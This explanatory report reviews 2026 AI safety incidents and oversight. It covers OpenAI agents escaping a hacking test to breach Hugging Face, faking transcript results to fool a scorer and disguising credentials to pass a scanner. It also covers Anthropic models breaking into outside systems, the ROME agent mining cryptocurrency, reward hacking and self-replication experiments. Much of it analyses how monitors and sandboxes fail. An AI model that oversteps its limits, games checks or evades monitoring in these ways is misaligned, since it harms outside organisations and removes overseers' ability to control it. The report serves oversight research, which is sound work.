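The companies responded mainly by fixing specific faults and promising evaluators more access. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses Rein found, and by 80,000 Hours' account it was patching others as they were discovered. OpenAI and Anthropic later committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company.

METR mainly recommended that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of risks from internal AI use. It also wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. After the July break-in, it added that companies should log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data.

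Chris Painter, METR's president, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in September. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Painter asked for more public information about capabilities, incidents and how well safeguards work. He also warned that the speed and volume of agent activity often make detailed human supervision impossible.

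Other evaluators support METR's decision to inspect companies instead of finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of agent monitoring, security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

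Critics object that the companies still choose the terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the step but says six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory.

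### The planned second round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by 20 November. Its inspections that autumn were narrower and covered one company at a time.

| Inspection | Company | Basis | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Internal models, their reasoning and unpublished information | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report |
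| Review of a misalignment assessment, 20 October | Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing |
| Monitoring pilot, 22 October | OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose this |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research, 5 November | Anthropic | Extensive unpublished data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose this |

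The OpenAI pilot was the closest thing to a second assessment of opportunity. METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's recent actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account and the public a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

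Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. METR's November work went deeper. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how METR weighed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

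On 20 November METR published some newer evidence on means in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

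That fits the pattern from early 2026, when poor judgement was the main obstacle to a robust rogue deployment. But designing an evaluation and avoiding detection are different skills, and Anthropic alone had finished training several unreleased models since July. METR's upper bound applies to the models from February and March, and nobody has published an equivalent bound covering their successors at all four companies.

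## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, two months after METR published its report, a large group of agents from OpenAI, one of the four companies, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the intruder out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

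On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators drew on about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged and six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to events up to 13 July and could redact unpublished information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of both.

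### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a specified flaw and has to use it to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

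Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The isolation failed because the agents reached one another and the internet by misusing an internal service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a request for help where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

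The dates below come from the two August reports, except the date of Hugging Face's announcement, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
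| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
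| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood investigation appear |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On his personal website, Dubach counts 17,613 actions in the timeline that Hugging Face later released.

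OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in almost by accident. While investigating its own alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's report still describes them mainly as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were instead trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their attempts.

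By then the agents had little need for answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. An agent with an impossible task could not pass this check honestly, so the agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier test runs.

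The agents were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting their calculated flags at the start, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The evidence on motive comes from a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or the records of other runs. When the investigators had a classifier assign each agent one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, since an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer behaved. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not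 rule them out.

In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents overreach when a task is too hard for them.

The agents cooperated more extensively than any METR had described by then. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up any chance of passing by ending their own runs to test an idea for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to channels it had not approved.

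The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned about the attack: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report.

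### Which safeguards worked

OpenAI had most of the usual safeguards somewhere in the company, but several did not cover these tests.

| Safeguard | Did it cover the tests? | Did it record anything? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Yes, except for the shared service | The service stored the agents' messages | A team noticed the board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
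| Security monitoring of networks and accounts | Yes | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Staff let the test continue in June, rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, and stopped the tests on 19 July |
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning | No | The transcripts held the reasoning, but no monitor read it | Only after the attack |
| Hacking filters, standard instructions and automatic review of risky commands | No | No | No |
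| Hugging Face's own defences | They covered its systems | They blocked some suspicious requests | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff traced the suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. They had the essential facts two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

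A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and staff who investigated found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Replacing the service also wiped the message board. The new service came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet.

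The successful alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert helps only if somebody stops the run, and nobody did in June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

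In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the hacking filters, because they would have blocked the test. That reason does not apply to a monitor, which can raise an alarm without changing what the model can do.

Investigators also depended on transcripts that the agents had tried to falsify. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked command results. All the fakes they found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

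### No sign of self-replication

OpenAI's report does not mention any model weights leaving the company or any copies of its models on other machines, but it does not explicitly rule out either. The METR and Redwood team did not investigate how far the security breach extended.

The agents placed small programs on Hugging Face's servers and in a test environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. These programs only carried out commands and sent back results. The model that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so the programs were not replicas of the agents.

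The way the attack faded also suggests that there were no independent copies. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, though copies running on other machines could have carried on.

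The incident is not a clear case of what METR calls a rogue deployment either, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents and knew they were running. But the staff did not know what the agents were doing.

However, notes and stolen keys outlasted the agents that left them. Agents near the end of their runs passed files of findings to others with more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. Responders therefore had to clear out what a run had left behind as well as end it.

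### Containment and the training pause

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day they prevented ExploitGym from running and initially blocked all outgoing connections from the test environment.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Although OpenAI owned the hardware and controlled the weights, it needed ten days from the alert to find every version it has reported.

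OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, on its newest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the general pause lasted two weeks and that the largest run restarted on 28 August. Another incident led to a further pause in September.

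There was good reason to pause this kind of training in particular. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training by getting around the intended limits of their tasks, and that they did this more often as training went on. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. A pause alone would not correct this, so its value depends on whether OpenAI changed what its training rewards. It says it is adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping.

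### Poor security or a new kind of risk

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how often OpenAI missed the signs or failed to act on them. Much of what else went wrong was also ordinary poor security. Many agents shared one credential, the supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet through the shared service, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. OpenAI concludes that established principles such as least privilege and strong isolation remain as important as ever.

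Others see the agents' behaviour as the main lesson. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to OpenAI, it was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. No person directed them, and they found several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The investigators think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because agents also overwrote one another's work and followed mistaken theories.

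Between 25 and 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs with open internet access, so there was no isolation to break. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving the Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack. A faulty sandbox cannot explain these actions, so they support the view that the agents' behaviour is a problem in itself. The 8% rate also suggests that this behaviour was far from universal.

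The Institute's rate is hard to compare with OpenAI's, because the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched but nearly all of those that had spent several hours on the message board. Seeing other agents take part may have persuaded many to join. The agents on the board were also unrepresentative, since most had found it while looking for a way around an impossible task.

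OpenAI's experience in early July is the best evidence that repairing security faults is not enough. Its staff closed the flaws they had found, revoked the credentials and informed the software's maker, as a security team should after a break-in. But when the tests resumed, many tasks were still impossible, and the main model had been trained while agents were already using such boards. The agents soon found flaws that the repairs had not covered. Stronger isolation might well have kept them out of Hugging Face, but it would have had to withstand thousands of agents looking for a way through. Stopping the test on 27 June required only that someone treat the agents' behaviour as a reason to do so.

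## Monitoring at Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave other developers reason to ask whether their own agents had done something similar undetected. Anthropic reviewed its stored transcripts and found that its agents had, in some cases months earlier.

Reading old transcripts is the slowest way to notice an unauthorised action. A developer can also check a run in progress, as OpenAI does with some of its models, or rely on network alerts, which is how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba learned what its agent was doing.

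### Searching stored transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a first search, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which the company's model, Claude, might have reached the internet. Staff stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic began notifying the organisations concerned on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

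In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, which had a nearly identical name, and took data from the company's systems in four runs. In another, the newer Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

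To save time, Anthropic had used what it calls an agentic search, presumably one in which an AI agent chose where to look instead of applying the same test to every file. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. In that set, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January.

Anthropic seems to have erred in choosing which transcripts to search. It looked at runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it had been wrong about which machines were online, and that same error had made the breaches possible. A search that relies on the company's understanding of its systems will tend to miss whatever that understanding leaves out.

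The January transcript also contained a warning sign unrelated to internet access. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because it could no longer complete the task, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. An alert for failed attempts to quit would have been easy to build and might have led someone to check the run before the break-in.

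Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not hold dozens of similar break-ins, but it is weaker evidence of how many the search would miss. A search that overlooked half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The first scan also dropped transcripts without signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that started extra copies of itself on the company's own machines. METR considered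 this kind of small rogue deployment plausible.

At least one of the three incidents from the first search dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, while the January breach had gone unnoticed for about seven. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers to him suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, since the company says it began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

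Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The four incidents took place in seven runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. The reviewing program would also have had to identify the incident in the transcript.

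The victims were no quicker to notice the intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July were unaware of them, but the software registry's own security system removed the harmful package within an hour.

OpenAI has also reviewed its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This number can't be compared directly with Anthropic's four incidents, because the two companies may use different thresholds for seriousness. It does suggest that many outside organisations besides Hugging Face were affected.

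OpenAI's records also contained early evidence of what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for other agents on the shared software service on 12 May, two months before the attack.

### False alarms in 481 million transcripts

Checking every transcript avoids the weakness of sampling, but it produces many false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand would raise about 481,000 false alarms over 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 40,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. Even if the monitor also caught all seven runs that mattered, only about one alarm in 69,000 would be real.

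An error rate of one in a thousand, though excellent for most purposes, is too high here because the cases are so rare. To limit false alarms to 100, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one transcript in about 4.8 million.

Anthropic's first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. If Claude wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the 9.2 million, people would have about 9,200 transcripts to read, which would take less than 800 hours. The disadvantage is that a real case can be missed at either stage. If each stage catches 95% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch about 90%.

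Too many alarms can also make reviewers less accurate. Anthropic runs automated checks on its training environments, which are the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. A person had to judge each environment that the checks flagged. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in use longer than necessary.

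### Why OpenAI began checking sequences of actions

A monitor that runs while an agent is working can prevent damage as well as detect it. OpenAI built one after trouble with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this model often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models would usually stop and go back to the user.

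In one test, the model was given a task from a public competition to find a faster way of training a small language model. It was told to post its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat service, but under the competition's rules, participants had to submit theirs on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its result to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method, and several used it in their own entries.

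In another case, the model discovered that other systems had solved its problem and tried to obtain their private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It explained what it was doing both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

A check on single commands would struggle with both cases. Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub, and only the earlier instruction about Slack makes it a violation here. The disguised credential was harder still to catch, because the model had changed the command specifically to pass the check. Someone reading the whole record would see that, after a refusal, the model tried the same thing again in a different form. A filter that examines each command separately has no record of the refusal, so it treats a repeated attempt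 like a first one.

The same applies to an agent that copies itself through a series of routine commands. A monitor is much more likely to recognise the copy as unauthorised if it can compare the whole series with the task the user set.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, because it had found that models got worse at this as runs went on. It also added a monitor that reads the sequence of actions as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then decides whether to let the model continue.

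Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in the weeks after the model's return.

The missed incidents are more worrying than their label suggests. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, and only a time-out prevented it from running. Without a good reason, it also logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach some belonging to other employees. In a third case, it unnecessarily started a second Codex agent with the safeguards switched off. Even if the second agent did nothing harmful, monitors most need to catch an agent starting a less restricted one without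 asking, because this is a first step towards the kind of deployment that METR was looking for.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. No reasoning monitor had covered the test those agents were taking. Since the spring, Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of the coding agents its staff use, run the most autonomous ones in sandboxes or under auto mode's classifier, and used software to review changes to its infrastructure code. It now concedes that this work left a similar gap because it did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies had monitored everyday work more closely than the hacking tests, where they had deliberately switched off other protections.

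### How quickly a monitor has to act

In Anthropic's incidents, the time available to intervene varied widely. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful package at about its 1,400th. Since the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, a person would probably have had at least seven hours to intervene. Opus 4.7 left much less time. It came across the real company at action 1,816, and 25 actions later it was downloading the email addresses of the company's users. At an even pace, those 25 actions would have taken between 7 and 25 minutes.

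Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools automatically pause worrying activity if the company's safety and security teams can't resolve an alert within the 30-minute limit. This improves on alerting only the user, who wants the task finished and may approve the activity without scrutiny. A pause at 30 minutes would have stopped the package, but possibly not the download.

If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the known incidents. It was built in response to those incidents, so its performance on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour is less certain.

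Blocking actions immediately also makes false alarms more disruptive. Mythos 5's run had about 1,880 actions. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 85% of harmless runs of that length. OpenAI made its first monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions. Anthropic doesn't use its ordinary hacking filters in hacking tests because they would flag so much of what the tests require.

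Warning the model is a milder response, but the effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the record, but 40% of the time when three more steps followed it. A monitor that only warns would have to repeat the warning constantly, so ending the run or waiting for a person's decision is safer.

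### What a model's reasoning reveals

In its spring report, METR was hopeful about monitors that read a model's reasoning. The behavior of OpenAI's long-running model supports this view, since the model wrote openly about getting around the scanner. Anthropic's test results are more mixed.

Anthropic ran several monitors over the three incidents from its July disclosure. One was auto mode's classifier, which judges actions without seeing the agent's explanations. Another was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, mainly to catch sabotage and very reckless behaviour. Anthropic tested the offline monitor with and without access to the model's reasoning.

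| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Caught the incident because the model wrote that it had caused harm |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No figure | Flagged nothing |

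Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The offline monitor treated this claim as true and the attack as permitted, so Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. In the research model's case, only the reasoning revealed the incident. The actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which is probably also why auto mode's classifier blocked so few of them.

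The obvious remedy is to run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raises an alarm. That would have caught all three incidents, but it could produce up to twice as many false alarms. Anthropic says it is making its offline monitor harder to mislead, and in the meantime has added another classifier for incidents of this kind.

Like the monitor, people at Anthropic took what the model wrote at face value. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

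Several experiments led to the change. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when the record stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

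These results don't show that Mythos 5 was lying. The researchers found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and they relied heavily on other models to classify what it wrote. But if a model's statements about its situation have little effect on what it does, a monitor that depends on them will misjudge the danger whether or not the statements are sincere.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Developers try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model might learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning that leaves out its real plans. In early 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning because of software faults. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. The companies in METR's inspection had said only that they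 did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible, which does not rule out accidental training like Anthropic's.

A live monitor can create the same problem during training, because a model that loses its reward whenever it is flagged may learn to avoid being flagged rather than stop the behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified its blocking classifier before using it in training. The company had paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or an improved classifier at the end of August.

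### Network alarms during ROME's training

A firewall applies rules about which machines may contact which others. It doesn't process a model's reasoning, so the model can't influence it with arguments. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called ROME, reports that such rules were enough to expose the agent.

The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME for coding and other multi-step work when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Others looked like traffic from cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money.

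The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. It then found from the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the activity itself.

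None of the tasks asked for or required any of this. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have allowed remote access to the machine. It also diverted some training GPUs to mining.

The matching times are good evidence that ROME's commands caused the traffic, but they don't explain why it issued them. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which would mean the agent picked it up while learning to complete tasks. That makes some sense for the outside connection, since extra access can help with a task, but it's harder to see how mining would help. Hidden instructions in the training material are another possible explanation, since many of the team's training tasks came from public code and developer forums. The account includes no log excerpts or count of the incidents,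 which makes it difficult to choose between these explanations. It also doesn't describe any copying of the model.

In response, the team sorted the problems it found in its logs into categories and built practice tasks with similar hazards, such as a coding job that gives the agent an incentive to alter protected system files. It then added examples of an agent completing such tasks safely to the model's training data.

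The firewall worked here even though nobody had set it up to monitor an AI agent. It raised the same alarm it would have raised for a human intruder, so the team needed the training records to identify the source. But network alarms go off only when traffic breaks a rule. Anthropic's test machines had an open path to the internet by mistake, so the connections that led to the four breaches probably broke no network rule.

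For this reason, it helps to forbid everything that a task doesn't require. During a security drive that started in April, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Under this rule, any unexpected connection is a violation, so an alarm is much more likely to indicate a real problem. But the rule did not cover the outside partner's test environment, where the breaches happened.

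### The September pause at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its own network rules after another incident in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months. The pause also came amid reports that its agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from American government websites.

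The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. Training now runs without internet access.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, as the agents in July had done. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

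The company also drew some reassurance from the exercise because, according to its statement in The Tribune, none of the routes it found onto the internet was both easy to use and invisible to its monitors. This does not rule out routes that escape monitoring but take effort to exploit, and OpenAI's long-running model had already spent an hour looking for a way out of a sandbox just to submit a competition entry. The finding also covers only the routes that OpenAI's own agents found in 11 days.

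## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other servers

No published investigation of the summer's incidents reports that an agent copied its own model to another machine. Evidence about self-replication comes instead from experiments in which researchers set up both the agent's machine and a destination for the copy. In these experiments, the agent has gradually had to do more of the work. In 2024 it only had to start a second copy of itself on a machine it already controlled, but by May 2026 it first had to break into another machine.

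### Fudan University's trials

This line of work began in December 2024 with *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team built agents from two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, and told each agent to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a second copy of the model and harness was running at the end and did not depend on the first. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model ever refused.

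Ten trials give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for Qwen and from 24% to 76% for Llama. Even the low ends of these ranges supported the team's main point that OpenAI and Google had recently reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for models more capable than these two.

Some failures were basic. In three trials, Llama did not recognize that the copy would need its own model server. In another, an agent trying to fix a suspected port conflict ended the process running its own model, which shut the agent down.

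In these trials, the agents copied themselves onto the same computer they were running on. Pan and colleagues report that an agent had earlier copied itself between two computers on a local network, but they moved the repeated trials to a single isolated machine for safety. The 50% and 90% rates therefore don't measure how often an agent can copy itself to another server.

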